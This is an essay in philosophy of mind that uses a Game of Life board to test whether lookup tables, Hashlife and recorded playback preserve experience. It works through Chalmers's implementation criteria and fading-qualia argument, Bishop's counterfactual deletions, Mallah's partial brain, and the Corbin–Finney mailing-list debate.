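
How we read the definition matters most for the whole-board table. One example is the dead cell just above the centre of the blinker. Any given pattern of this cell and its eight neighbours occurs in 65,536 different boards, because the other 16 cells can vary freely. The table has a separate entry for each of these boards, but all 65,536 entries contain the same next state for the cell. Switching a light outside this neighbourhood on or off therefore makes the machine read a different entry with the same next state for the cell. Every conditional about neighbours is therefore true.

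The whole-board table also behaves like the rule under some kinds of damage. Suppose the wire that reports one light to the machine gets stuck, so that the machine always reads that light as off. Under the rule, this can affect only that light and its eight neighbours. The same is true of the table, because the entry the machine reads by mistake still has the right states for all the other lights.

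So if the displayed cells are the components, the whole-board table passes. The cells occupy distinct regions, each can be changed independently, and every board leads to the right successor. Chalmers's remarks about lookup tables don't settle the matter, because they concern Block's table, which stores outputs for series of inputs and has nothing that corresponds to the cells of a board or the neurons of a brain. In the 2012 paper he suggests that such a table might behave like a person and have no mind. Here the whole-board table is only part of the machine, and the lights are the parts whose interaction is in question.

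### What would exclude the whole-board table?

Anyone who thinks that the whole-board table doesn't run Life has to base that view on how the table gets from one board to the next. They could require a separate mechanism for each cell. If each cell has its own counting circuit and one circuit breaks, one light goes wrong on many different boards. If someone erases one entry of the whole-board table, all 25 lights lose their next state, but only when that board comes up. But an ordinary computer running Life uses one processor to update each cell in turn, and if its adder breaks, all the lights can go wrong. Requiring separate mechanisms would therefore exclude most of the machines that have ever run the game.

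It would also conflict with one of Chalmers's own thought experiments. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons with demons that play the same causal roles, then merging neighbouring demons until a single demon maintains the whole organisation. He thinks the experiences would survive and would belong to the system, not to the demon. It isn't clear why a demon who had memorised a whole-board table would be worse at maintaining the organisation than one who counted each cell's neighbours.

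Chalmers does suggest two additions to his definition, but to solve a different problem. He found that a system could falsely implement an automaton with components if each part copied the previous states of all the parts, together with the input. Each part would build up a complete record, which we could then map to whatever state we need. With three components, the system triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger. No such system could exist for long, but Chalmers thinks it has the wrong causal structure and would like to exclude it in principle. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring the states to be causally relevant in the right way. He leaves the details of both for future work.

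Uniformity seems the more promising of these for the whole-board table. Under the rule, one mechanism produces every birth. In the table, 65,536 separate entries give the same next state to the cell above the blinker, and they agree only because whoever filled in the table used the rule. But the neighbourhood table also has separate entries that agree for the same reason, though fewer of them, and a table for two-by-two blocks falls somewhere in between. It's hard to see where uniformity would end, and I doubt that a cutoff somewhere between 512 and 33 million entries could determine whether anyone experiences the smell of coffee.

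Another possible criterion comes from *Computational Implementation* (2016), which says that a program encodes instructions and the computation has to conform to them. If the instruction is to count live neighbours, neither the whole-board table nor the neighbourhood table conforms. If the instruction only specifies a cell's next state, given its neighbours, both tables conform.

The idea of a combinatorial-state automaton doesn't itself favour the local route. In *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, Brown argues that these automata represent algorithms poorly and are too powerful, since they can perform any computation in a single step. They can do this because each component's next state may depend on the entire list of states in any way. A machine that went straight from the morning's first board to its last, for every possible first board, would therefore implement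 such an automaton. Brown also argues that finite combinatorial-state automata without input still have trivial implementations much like those they were meant to avoid. This objection is serious here because the coffee board is finite and has no input.

Chalmers is content for now with an account that gives the right results for physically possible systems. A whole-board table for a mind is not physically possible, but one for the blinker's 25 cells would fit easily on a phone. His current definition therefore counts a machine that anyone could build as running Life on those cells, and people who think the machine isn't running Life will need one of the missing clauses.

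### Deleting what never runs

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues against the strong conditionals themselves. He begins with a machine that Alan Turing described in 1950, a wheel that moves through three positions, one each second, unless a brake stops it. Each position has two possible successors if we don't know what the brake is doing, but only one if we know that it stays off. In the same way, Bishop argues, a computer running any program on a known input for a limited time goes through a single sequence of states. Putnam's method can find such a sequence in any open system.

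Chalmers would answer that this line is only a trace. So Bishop imagines two robots. The first runs a program that satisfies all of Chalmers's conditions, and we suppose that this robot has experiences. The second gets its sequence of states from an open physical system by Putnam's mapping. Both face a red square the whole time and report its colour. At each branch in the first robot's run, Bishop deletes a sequence of states that the robot doesn't enter, until no branches remain. He takes the result to be a copy of the second robot.

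If the first robot has a bright experience of red and the last one doesn't, the experience must change somewhere along the way. But each robot differs from the one before it only in lacking some states that neither would have entered. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting these states could affect what the robot experiences. He concludes that all the robots have the same experience, and that if computation is enough for experience, every open system has it too. Bishop models his argument on Chalmers's own argument about replacing neurons one at a time.

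The talk abstract *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* presents the argument as a dilemma. If computation needs little or no causal structure, what a system computes depends too much on the observer to explain consciousness. If it needs a lot, as Chalmers thinks, the explanation has to refer to states and transitions that never occur.

For the blinker, the engineer can erase the 485 unused entries of the neighbourhood table one by one. By Chalmers's definition, the machine stops running Life when he erases the first. On a board big enough for a mind, all 512 patterns would probably occur somewhere during the morning, so a single shared table would have no unused entries to erase. He would have to give each cell its own table, or use the whole-board table, in which almost every entry is unused.

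Bishop reports an objection from Chalmers that the last robot is no longer sensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. He replies by imagining that the link between the first robot's camera and its frame store, the memory that holds the current image, breaks so that the store always contains a red square. The robot will now report red whatever is in front of it. But its program is intact and reads the same data as before, so its experience of red should be unchanged, much like a hallucination. Bishop infers that insensitivity to input doesn't matter.

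In a short published reply, Chalmers says that it isn't obvious how the gradual deletions would work for an automaton with components, but he grants that something like them is possible. He thinks they would gradually destroy the robot's cognitive states, such as its beliefs. In his own argument about neurons, the subject's beliefs and judgements stay the same throughout, which makes it hard to accept that the experience fades. Bishop's series doesn't preserve them, so the same reasoning doesn't apply. Chalmers responds to the point about the broken camera link by saying that a blind person also lacks sensitivity to visual input but still has cognitive processes that would respond differently if their own states were different. A humanoid programmed in advance to go through one fixed series of brain states has no such processes. He finds it most plausible that the blind person is conscious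 and the humanoid is not.

Chalmers seems clearly right about the camera. A program given a fixed image can still respond to other images, but the deletions remove this ability. The Life board has no camera, but a board driven by the rule is still sensitive to each of its cells.

Chalmers's answer about beliefs is less satisfying. We can reasonably say that a belief consists partly in what its owner would do in other circumstances, so a robot that can no longer respond to other circumstances has lost its beliefs. It is much less natural to say this about how red looks at a given moment. Chalmers admits that it may be hard to see how counterfactual sensitivity could affect an intrinsic property such as consciousness, but he replies that it's hard to see how any physical property could. He thinks the connection between physical facts and experience is contingent, and he sees no special difficulty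 in a connection that involves dispositions. This is consistent, but it gives less to people who don't share his view of that connection. Maudlin's machine Olympia raises the same difficulty. In 1996 Chalmers mentioned Maudlin's argument only in a note, saying that it needed a full treatment of its own.

Bishop's conclusion about rocks doesn't follow from the deletions. After the engineer erases the 485 idle entries, the machine still reads each cell and its neighbours, and the present lights still cause the next ones. To turn this machine into playback, the engineer must disconnect the table from the lights and connect it to a step counter, which changes what happens during the run. Getting from playback to a rock takes a further step, because a rock has no lights and we can find the blinker in it only by deciding afterwards which of its states count as "flat" and "upright".

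The same problem may affect the robot. Bishop explains in a note that he replaces each branching transition with a linear one. If the robot used to test its input at each branch and now moves on without testing, the deletion has removed something that happened on every run. If the test remains and only the unused continuation is gone, the final robot still checks for a red square at every branch, which a rock does not do.

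Anyone who takes Chalmers's definition as the exact condition for having an experience must believe that the experience depends on each unused entry in a table, and the deletions make that hard to believe. A person could give up that belief and still hold that the smell of coffee requires the lights to act on one another. She would then say that the smell persists with the stripped tables but ends with playback.

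## Replacing a mind piece by piece (1995 onward)

Bishop took the gradual form of his argument from Chalmers (1995), who was defending the view Bishop attacked. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, and argues that the person's experiences would not change. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the smell of coffee. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) rejects Chalmers's argument but calls it perhaps the strongest argument for substrate independence.

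Chalmers uses piece-by-piece replacement to defend organisational invariance, the principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has the same experiences. He uses "functional organisation" to mean the way the states of a system's components depend on one another and on the system's inputs. This organisation is fine-grained enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do.

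### Fading qualia and dancing qualia

Suppose the principle is false. Then a silicon system, Robot, could have chips that affect one another exactly as a certain person's neurons do, yet experience nothing. Chalmers derives an implausible result from this in five steps.

1. A series of systems leads from the person to Robot. Each has one more chip than the last, and each chip does the same local job as the neuron it replaces, so the functional organisation is the same throughout.
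2. The person at the start is watching a noisy basketball game, and Robot at the end experiences nothing. Somewhere in between, experience must either stop suddenly or fade.
3. It is very unlikely to stop suddenly. Replacing a single neuron could then remove a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law contains a jump like that.
4. If it fades, somebody in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only faint experiences. Joe sees pale pink where the person sees bright red, and feels a twinge where the person has a throbbing headache. But since his organisation is the same as the person's, he says and judges that the red is bright and his head is throbbing.
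5. A conscious being who is rational, and whose thinking works normally, is very unlikely to be so wrong about his own experience.

Robot is therefore probably conscious. John Searle had suggested that the patient might instead know he is going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could correspond to the new belief that he is going blind, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

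The fading argument shows at most that Robot is conscious. Chalmers's second argument is meant to show that its experiences are also the same as the person's. Suppose that where the person sees red, her silicon counterpart sees blue. If we replace a tenth of her brain at a time, at least one step must make a noticeable difference to the experience, because ten changes too small to notice can't add up to the change from red to blue. We take the system just before that step and install the step's silicon circuit beside the neurons it duplicates, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain. Each flip makes the apple on her desk change from looking red to looking blue, or back, while she is looking straight at it. She notices nothing, because the rest of her brain carries on as it would have done without the flip. In 1995 Chalmers found these dancing qualia even harder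 to accept than fading ones, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now thinks the fading argument is stronger.

Chalmers grants that fading and dancing qualia are logically possible and claims only that they are very unlikely given the laws of our world. He also admits that the switch can't test whether experience depends on a system's speed or its history.

### From the rule to the neighbourhood table

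Suppose each light on the coffee board has its own counting circuit, and the engineer replaces these circuits, one at a time, with copies of the 64-byte neighbourhood table. We have to assume that a chip could do a neuron's local job, but we can check that the table does the circuit's, because each takes nine bits and returns one, and they agree in all 512 cases. If the table also returns its bit within the same clock tick, the organisation stays the same at every stage, including what would happen if somebody deleted a cell. The woman on the board makes the same remarks about the coffee, and would have given the same answers to any question.

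If the smell faded as the engineer installed the tables, she would be in Joe's position halfway through. The engineer could also give every light both a circuit and a table, and flip all the switches a thousand times while she lifts the cup.

The gradual replacement argument is harder to oppose here than in its original form. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can have experiences has a reason to expect a loss when chips replace neurons, but doesn't accept that the board could smell anything in the first place. Someone who does accept this, but expects the smell to fade, would have to believe that counting three live neighbours contributes to the smell and that looking up the same result does not. A theory that ties experience to the wiring of the hardware itself, such as integrated information theory, might provide a relevant difference. Without such a theory, it's hard to see why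 the smell would fade, so the argument works in this case if it works in any.

### Hashlife

The engineer can also replace larger pieces. A block table for a two-by-two patch handles four cells at once but still advances them one step at a time. Bill Gosper's algorithm, now called Hashlife, stores the futures of much larger blocks and can skip the steps in between.

Gosper wanted to follow patterns on the board over very many steps. *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) describes a pattern that travels up the board and leaves debris behind it. Running such a pattern is probably the only way to find out whether it will go on forever, and this one took some 2,000 steps to settle into a regular trail.

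Hashlife divides the board into square blocks whose sides are powers of two. Cells outside a block can affect what happens inside it, but their influence moves inwards by at most one cell per step. A block of side 2ᵏ therefore determines its central square, half as wide, 2ᵏ⁻² steps later. For example, a 4×4 block determines its central 2×2 square one step later, and a 256×256 block determines its central 128×128 square 64 steps later.

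There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible 4×4 blocks. When a block first occurs, the program applies the rule to its four central cells and stores the result with the block. After that, it looks up the result whenever the same block occurs anywhere on the board.

For a new 8×8 block, the program first looks up nine overlapping 4×4 blocks inside it. Their results form the central 6×6 square one step later. The program then looks up four overlapping 4×4 blocks from this square, which gives the central 4×4 square after two steps. It stores that square with the 8×8 block, so the next time the block appears, one lookup replaces all thirteen, and the program doesn't produce the intermediate step. It builds the entries for larger blocks in the same way.

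Looking up stored results can save an enormous amount of computation. In *An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time*, Rokicki (2006) runs a pattern called the breeder for a trillion generations in less than a second, by which point it has about 1.3 × 10²¹ live cells.

A flat blinker in the centre of an otherwise empty 8×8 block shows what the program skips. Two steps later the blinker is flat again, so the program stores a flat blinker as the result. The upright blinker appears only while the program is working out the entry. Larger blocks also jump by an even number of steps, so a machine that uses only entries of this size or larger will go from flat to flat without ever producing an upright blinker again.

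Hashlife still responds to interference. If someone deletes the right-hand cell of the flat blinker between two jumps, the program looks up a different block, with two live cells, whose result is an empty centre. But nobody can delete a cell from the upright blinker, because the program jumps over the generation in which it would appear.

### Smelling coffee in skipped steps

*HashLife and Permutation City*, a 2016 blog post, raises the question of whether emulated people would still be conscious if a computer no longer explicitly worked out their daily lives. In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr argues that self-aware inhabitants of a Life board couldn't feel the difference, since the rules of their world haven't changed. He takes the example from Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

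Regehr must be right about anything the inhabitants could report. A remark on the board is a pattern of cells, and Hashlife gives the correct pattern at every step it produces. It doesn't follow that there was any experience during the steps it skipped. A person whose experience had gaps might not notice them, as Mogensen points out when discussing step 3 of the fading argument. Some psychologists take seriously the idea that ordinary consciousness consists of separate frames with gaps between them, and if it does, nobody is conscious during a gap to notice it.

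How much of the woman's life a lookup skips depends on the size of the block. A board detailed enough to reproduce a brain would presumably need many steps for each millisecond of her life, so if the program skipped every second step, each omission would be far too brief for her to experience. Hashlife saves work only when a block repeats exactly. Small blocks repeat constantly, but a block that contains her whole head repeats only if every cell in it is the same as before. To skip a minute of her life in one fetch, the program would need a block four times as wide, in cells, as the number of steps in that minute.

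Chalmers's principle doesn't settle whether she still smells the coffee, because the answer depends on what we count as the components. Hashlife leaves out states of the original organisation if the components are single cells that change at every step of Life, but not if they are whole blocks and each jump counts as one step. Chalmers says that the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain and that a coarser one might also work. If the blocks are much smaller than a simulated neuron and the jumps are shorter than anything a neuron could respond to, every simulated neuron still functions on time, and the argument about the neighbourhood table seems to apply here too.

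It does not carry over to a block that contains the woman, the cup and a full minute of their future. A single fetch takes the board from a full cup to an empty one without anyone on it drinking the coffee, though the woman remembers the smell afterwards. If the program computed an identical minute earlier, she could have smelled the coffee then, but it is hard to believe that fetching the stored result produces the experience of smelling it again. The stored result might not come from one continuous minute either, since the program can assemble it from smaller results that it first computed elsewhere on the board, at different times.

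This is close to Zuboff's story, in which one neuron's firing stands in for every firing of its type. However large the board and however long it runs, Hashlife never has to apply the rule to more than 65,536 blocks, provided it keeps all the results. This alone shouldn't worry anyone who accepts the neighbourhood table, because fetching a one-step result is just another way of following the rule. The problem arises when a single fetch covers enough time to contain an experience.

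### One cell on playback

Playback produces every step, but the cells no longer depend on one another. The smallest example is the blinker board with only its centre cell on playback. After the engineer deletes the blinker's right-hand end, the centre stays live when the board should be empty.

A neighbourhood table in the same place would have turned the cell off. On the ordinary run the table and the recording give identical outputs, but only the table does the same local job as the cell, because that requires the right output for every input the cell could receive, including inputs that never arrive. The recorded cell isn't affected by its neighbours, although it affects them. The first step of the fading argument is therefore false for a series of replacements that leads from the rule to playback, so it can't show that the smell would survive.

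The later steps may seem sufficient on their own. Suppose the engineer plays back only the cells that simulate the smell areas of the woman's brain and computes the rest with the rule. On an undisturbed morning, she still talks about the coffee. If she no longer experiences its smell, she is as wrong about her experience as Joe was about his.

Chalmers told Bishop that removing unused transitions would gradually destroy a system's beliefs, leaving no sound judgement that could be mistaken. In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah (2009) objects that this answer is inadequate when the only parts of the brain that have changed are ones that don't form beliefs. The objection applies here because all the cells behind the woman's beliefs follow the rule and would respond correctly to any other signals that reached them.

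Chalmers could reply that something is wrong with her, even though it doesn't show. If someone turned the coffee on the board into tea, the recorded areas would continue as before, and she would keep talking about coffee. Chalmers makes a similar point about blindness denial, in which blind patients believe they can see. He says their ability to form beliefs is impaired, so their mistakes don't count against step 5. But the comparison is imperfect, because her reasoning is intact and the fault is in the input it receives.

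### Mallah's partial brain

Mallah himself accepts that she is mistaken. He regards the substitute parts as a distraction and considers removing parts of a brain without replacing them. At the cut edges, we supply exactly the signals the missing parts would have sent, so whatever is left works as before. As the remnant shrinks, he argues, consciousness can't plausibly vanish all at once, and it can't stay the same either, so there must be less and less of it.

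His example is a person who adds 23 and 45 in her head. With her whole brain, she gets 68 and notices that she didn't need to carry a one. If we remove the parts that deal with the units and supply their signals from outside, the remnant still works out that a number in the twenties plus a number in the forties makes a number in the sixties, and still registers that there was nothing to carry. It doesn't know about 3 plus 5, and it can't find out that anything is missing. In the same way, a remnant with intact beliefs but no visual system would believe that it was seeing.

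The engineer removes the light at the centre of the blinker and sends its eight neighbours a steady signal that it is on. The other 24 cells behave exactly as before. A recorded cell sends its neighbours the same signal but also has a light. Mallah argues that the two cases are equivalent for a computational functionalist, so Bishop's series is a series of smaller and smaller partial brains. If so, we have no reason to think that the last system has the experience of the first. On this view, each of Zuboff's scattered neurons, alone in its bath with its cartridge, would be a partial brain one neuron in size, and presumably too small to experience a pond.

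This answers Bishop, but it weakens the fading argument. If a remnant can lose its vision and still believe that it sees, step 5 isn't generally true. Mallah says that a committed opponent of functionalism could now claim that only the biological part of Joe's brain produces experience, and that his experience would become more and more partial as the chips went in. Losing the argument doesn't trouble Mallah, because as a reductive functionalist he thinks that a system with the same information and patterns of thought must be conscious in the same sense.

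The claim that a recorded part is equivalent to a missing one is disputable, because a recorded light still goes on and off at the right times. Anyone who accepts Maudlin's principle that experience supervenes on physical activity can agree with everything Mallah says about missing parts and still think that the recorded light matters. Computational functionalists can use Mallah's argument to resist Bishop, but it doesn't give others a reason to adopt computational functionalism.

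### Objections to replacing neurons

Critics of the original argument have mostly attacked its use of what the person says and believes. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) observes that the person's reports are guaranteed to stay the same whether or not any experience remains. His earlier paper on dancing qualia, *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), similarly argues that introspection could easily miss a real difference if the signals back to the front of the brain are the same after the flip. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), cites Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, something happens to the patient's experience as the chips go in, and people's experience can change without their experiencing the change.

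These objections undermine one of Chalmers's remarks. He imagines trying the switch on himself and says that his report of an unchanging red would be hard to dispute as evidence, but he would have given that report whether or not his experience changed.

His better argument is that if large changes in experience could escape notice, our own qualia might be dancing all the time, since the molecules in our brains constantly change while their functions stay the same. A biological theorist can reply that these changes leave neurons as neurons, whereas replacing them with silicon is a different kind of change, one that might make people unreliable judges of their own experience. That reply seems fair. In a related criticism reported by Mogensen, Block argues that Joe's introspection is misfiring completely, and that we can call him healthy only if we have already defined health by functional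 organisation.

The point about reports also applies to the neighbourhood table, because the woman on the board will praise the coffee whatever effect the tables have on her experience. However, biological theories give a reason to expect a loss of experience when chips replace neurons and not when a table replaces a counting circuit.

A separate objection is that exact substitutes for neurons are probably impossible. Seth draws on work by Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who argue that what neurons do depends closely on their chemistry. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some nerve impulses also seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of harmful molecules. Schwitzgebel concludes that probably only another biological neuron could copy a neuron's behaviour precisely enough.

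Chalmers had anticipated this. His principle concerns systems that share an organisation, so if silicon can't have the organisation of a brain, the principle is still true but doesn't apply to silicon. Seth responds that we can't learn much about our world by imagining something that its laws probably exclude. In the Life thought experiment, the objection applies to the assumption that a board could reproduce what a brain does, but not to replacing a cell, because a cell has no chemistry and a table of 512 entries duplicates it completely.

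Schwitzgebel offers a partial defence of substrate independence that doesn't rely on replacement. The observable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars, and it would be surprising if Earth had the only conscious beings, or if all the others shared our neurobiology in detail. So consciousness probably doesn't require those details, although it might require something that all living things share and silicon chips lack. This argument supports some flexibility about materials, but it doesn't help determine whether recordings are conscious, because they differ from the original run in organisation.

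### Small steps towards a recording

Mogensen describes a possibility that the fading argument leaves out. Suppose we replace a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it becomes indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle is standing there, but there is never a bronze of anybody else. Perhaps it is likewise indeterminate whether Joe has the person's vivid experience, though he definitely doesn't have a faint one. In that case, nobody who is definitely conscious is badly wrong about his own experience.

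This works only if experience belongs to the overall pattern of brain activity, so that no part of the pattern can produce a piece of experience by itself. Otherwise, if we replaced the visual neurons first, Joe would definitely lack visual experience and not notice. Mallah accepts this kind of outcome, but Mogensen has to deny it.

Mogensen is defending biological theories, but a computational functionalist could say the same about playback. As the engineer converts more of the coffee board to the recording, it becomes less clear that the board is running the woman's mind. There need not be a particular cell whose conversion ends her experience of the smell, or a stage at which she smells the coffee faintly.

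So a gradual path to the recording doesn't show that the recording has the experience. Removing grains one at a time can turn a heap of sand into something that isn't a heap. Chalmers denies that his argument is this kind of puzzle. He allows for a continuum, and he rejects the cases in the middle for the separate reason that Joe would be wrong about his experience while his organisation was still intact. The small steps only make a sudden stop look arbitrary, and the rest of the argument depends on preserving the organisation.

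On the small Life board, each of the 25 cells depends on eight neighbours, for a total of 200 connections. If the engineer replaces the counting circuits with neighbourhood tables, all 200 connections remain at every stage. If he converts the cells to playback instead, each conversion removes eight connections, and none remain after the last.

A comment in the online discussion *time panpsychism and substrate independence* makes a similar distinction. Going from a physical system to a computational simulation loses the physics. Going on to a simulation that only reproduces the behaviour loses the counterfactual possibilities, and a simulation that nobody runs also loses actual occurrence. Any of these losses could affect consciousness, and accepting the first doesn't commit someone to accepting the second, even when the second is spread over 25 conversions. Those who think the recording smells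 the coffee need another argument, such as one from Maudlin's principle about physical activity.

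## Lee Corbin's Life board and the giant lookup table (2001–2008)

Corbin was convinced that lookup tables have no experiences, but he worried that he couldn't prove it. His tables derive from a machine that Ned Block described in 1981, which carries on a typed conversation by lookup. Block imagined people writing out every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It would pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own and displayed only that of the people who wrote those conversations.

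Block's machine stores only remarks, so it leaves out whatever a person thinks or feels but doesn't say. *Re: 3 possible views of "consciousness"*, a post on the Everything mailing list, raises this objection. The writer doubts that a table that could imitate him for ten seconds would experience what he does in that time, because much of what goes on in his mind can't be expressed in ten seconds of talk.

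Corbin's tables avoid the objection, because they also store the state of the mind itself. On 30 March 2001 Corbin put a question to James Rogers, another member of the Extropians list, where people discussed uploaded minds and other future technologies. Suppose that Rogers is about to read the end of a murder mystery that has absorbed him for weeks, and that for those five minutes a table made by God will replace his brain. Every millisecond the table takes 30 bits of input from his surroundings and 60 bits for his present state, and the resulting 90-bit address holds his next state and a tiny action. Should Rogers look forward to finding out who did it? (Sixty bits are too few to describe even an eight-by-eight Life board, so the figure is surely much too low for a brain, but nothing in the question depends on it.)

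Rogers had argued that any program with finitely many states can be rewritten as a table, so rejecting the table means denying that the brain is such a system. Corbin agreed that the program could be rewritten but still thought that being the program was different from being the table. He said that lookup tables were the reason he was no longer a functionalist.

### Gels on the board

The following month Corbin (2001), in *Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*, tried to turn this conviction into an argument. He chose the Game of Life because it moves in discrete generations. His board is a gigantic array of electric lights, with circuitry underneath that produces each generation from the last. He assumes that a person or a civilisation on such a board would have exactly the feelings we have, and apologises to the non-functionalists on the list for not arguing the point.

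Then he replaces the circuitry with a mechanical arm that lays a series of gels on the board in order. Each gel is a sheet with spots of bright fluorescent paint showing one generation of the run. Somebody watching would see a civilisation develop, but according to Corbin "the lights are on, but no one is home".

He compares the gels to a television re-creation of people being tortured. He sees no important moral problem in showing it if the set only arranges photons and aims them at the viewer. He thinks confusing a portrayal of suffering with an emulation of it would be a disservice to those who really suffer.

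The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a television picture leaves out almost everything about the victim, including what happens in the brain, while the gels show the state of every cell. Someone who thinks a recording has experiences will say that this completeness matters, so the comparison persuades only people who already regard a complete record as a portrayal. The gel example also changes more than it needs to, because the arm covers the lights with paint instead of switching them. Anyone who agrees with Maudlin that the same physical activity brings the same experience can accept that the gels have no experiences, because painted sheets don't behave physically like electric lights. A recording that switches the lights would be a harder case for Corbin.

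He cared about the answer partly because uploaded people might soon have to decide how much a repeated experience is worth. He also feared that if it mattered morally whether anyone played a recording, then every experience would already be happening in clouds of dust, looked at in the right way, and nothing anyone does would matter. This is an argument from an unwelcome consequence, and it needs the premise that no line separates an ordered stack of gels from dust.

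Corbin concludes that giant lookup tables are not conscious, but he leaves open what he calls the deeper question of whether a complete table, containing every possibility, is conscious. The gels are an abbreviated table, a single path through the complete one, and he admits that nothing in his post rebuts what the programmer Hal Finney had said about the complete table in March. He hopes to refute that too, "maybe later," to keep his world-view simple.

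### Three cases

Anders Sandberg replied the next day with a question about the arm. He thought something would have to guide it, and that this guide would need to retain a representation of the whole complex state. In that case the gels would be no different from Finney's table.

Corbin answered on 26 April by separating three ways to get the next generation.

Under what Corbin called microcausality, the board computes each generation causally and locally. A glider, a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally, moves because of where it was one generation earlier, whatever is happening elsewhere on the board. Corbin compares it with a nerve impulse, which travels along a fibre because of the electrical potential at nearly the same place an instant before. Under macrocausality, the machine calculates a hash, a number that identifies the configuration of the entire board, and uses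 it as the address of the next generation in a vast table. In sequenced fetching, the generations are already stored in some order, and the arm fetches the next one.

The rule and the neighbourhood table both seem to belong under microcausality. Macrocausality is a whole-board table with a hash added. Sequenced fetching is playback, so Corbin can tell Sandberg that the arm needs no representation of the board. It only has to track which gel comes next, and a 40-bit counter is enough for a trillion gels of any size.

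Corbin also said that he would probably win the dispute if macrocausality turned out to be more like sequenced fetching than like microcausality, and that he would certainly lose if it was more like microcausality. He would also lose if all three were equivalent.

Deleting a cell suggests that Corbin is wrong, because the whole-board table responds as the rule would, while the arm doesn't respond at all. His remaining argument is that the table is roundabout, since the machine has to read the entire board before it can move one glider. But the far side of the board affects only the address the machine looks up, not the glider's next move.

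Losing the argument would have forced Corbin to give up less than he feared. In his post of 24 April, the slide towards dust begins with playback, so he could have granted experience to the complete table, denied it to the gels, and kept all his moral concerns.

### Finney's defence of the complete table

In March, Finney made a claim, which Corbin quotes twice, about the index, the number that specifies where the machine looks. Finney argued that the index, written in binary, presumably carries as much information as a brain, and that each change from one index to the next is as causal and as dependent on experience as the changes in a brain from moment to moment.

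This is easy to check on the five-by-five board. The index is the 25 lights read as one number, so it captures the board's whole state. The entry at that index determines the next board and hence the next index. In playback, the index is the step number, which doesn't depend on which lights are on and would go up by one even if half of them were broken. Corbin conceded that the changing index was causal, and said only that it resembled the causality of our own experiences "to outward appearances".

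On 25 April Finney called the playback problem harder than the question of whether a computer can be conscious at all. He then applied Chalmers's test, under which a system runs a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Finney took this to mean that the system must generally handle any possible data as the program would. A playback machine fails the test because it has a single record and can't handle variations. The huge lookup table represents the full complexity of the program and so passes, although Finney allowed that there might be other reasons to doubt that it is conscious.

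Corbin replied that hashing a state and fetching whatever is stored at that address doesn't seem to mirror a tight causal computation. He admitted that this depends on what "formal structure" means. Chalmers's published definition supports Finney, because each light under a whole-board table responds to its neighbours as the rule requires. Corbin therefore needs a further condition on how the response comes about.

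In the same message, he makes such a condition harder to state. He explains that "locally" is there only to exclude influences from elsewhere. It wouldn't matter, he says, if somebody halted a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders, in the middle of its cycle and had people work out some of its generations by hand. They would be like the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows written rules for handling symbols he doesn't understand. But if a room full of people can replace the circuitry, the route from one generation to the next can be very indirect. Corbin presumably pictured them applying the rule to each cell. He doesn't explain why it would matter if they looked up the whole pattern in an enormous book instead.

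Finney also questions whether consciousness has a location. He asks the reader to imagine being smaller than a neuron and wandering through someone else's brain. Is the consciousness inside the neurons but not between them? Does it stop at the edge of the brain, or fade over some distance? In a computer, is it in the processor, the memory or the power supply? Nobody could build a meter to find out, and Finney suspects that we feel located in our heads only because our sense organs are there. He suggests that experience has no position in space, and perhaps none in time either. If so, it may be meaningless to ask whether a given thing is conscious.

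Corbin readily agreed that location in space doesn't matter. A functionalist, he said, has to accept a brain the size of a galaxy. If the signals from his amygdala to his hippocampus traveled by way of Andromeda while the rest of his brain waited in stasis, he would never know the difference. He couldn't see what Finney was trying to show with the point.

Maudlin's principle of supervenience on physical activity assumes that experiences happen at particular times. If Finney is right that they don't, the principle fails, and there is no longer a question of whether the smell of coffee occurs during the original run, the playback or both. This has a serious drawback, because Corbin's uploaded people would still have to decide whether to play the recording of the torture, and it wouldn't help them to be told that asking when an experience occurs is meaningless.

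By June, some members of the thread had left the Life board and returned to discussing machines that talk. Mike Lorrey thought that huge tables, pattern matching and a self-teaching chatterbot would together have some sort of sentience. Samantha Atkins called the result a complicated chat machine, and François-René Rideau objected that she had to show why such a table couldn't include enough special cases.

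### A hash between the board and the table

Corbin returned to the subject in 2008 on SL4, another mailing list. In a message on 14 April, he recalled that he had abandoned strict functionalism because doing so seemed the only way to avoid dismissing ordinary moral concerns about other people's suffering. He also explained what the hash was for.

Corbin began with a simple table for a board of a trillion by a trillion lights. The machine reads all 10²⁴ bits, row by row, and uses them as the address of the next generation. Corbin thought this made the connection between an address and its contents too simple. The address is only the board written out as a string, so a fairly trivial program could unpack it, apply the rule to each neighbourhood and arrive at the next state by what might be a genuine computation. He therefore added a perfect hash, which gives every board its own address but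 scrambles it so that nobody could calculate the next state from the address without first undoing the hash.

To do this to the small board, the engineer can shuffle the 33,554,432 entries of the whole-board table at random and keep a list of where each one went. The entry for the flat blinker might move from address 14,336 to 20,806,117, but it would still contain the upright blinker. At each step the machine reads the lights, finds the entry's new address in the list and fetches the entry.

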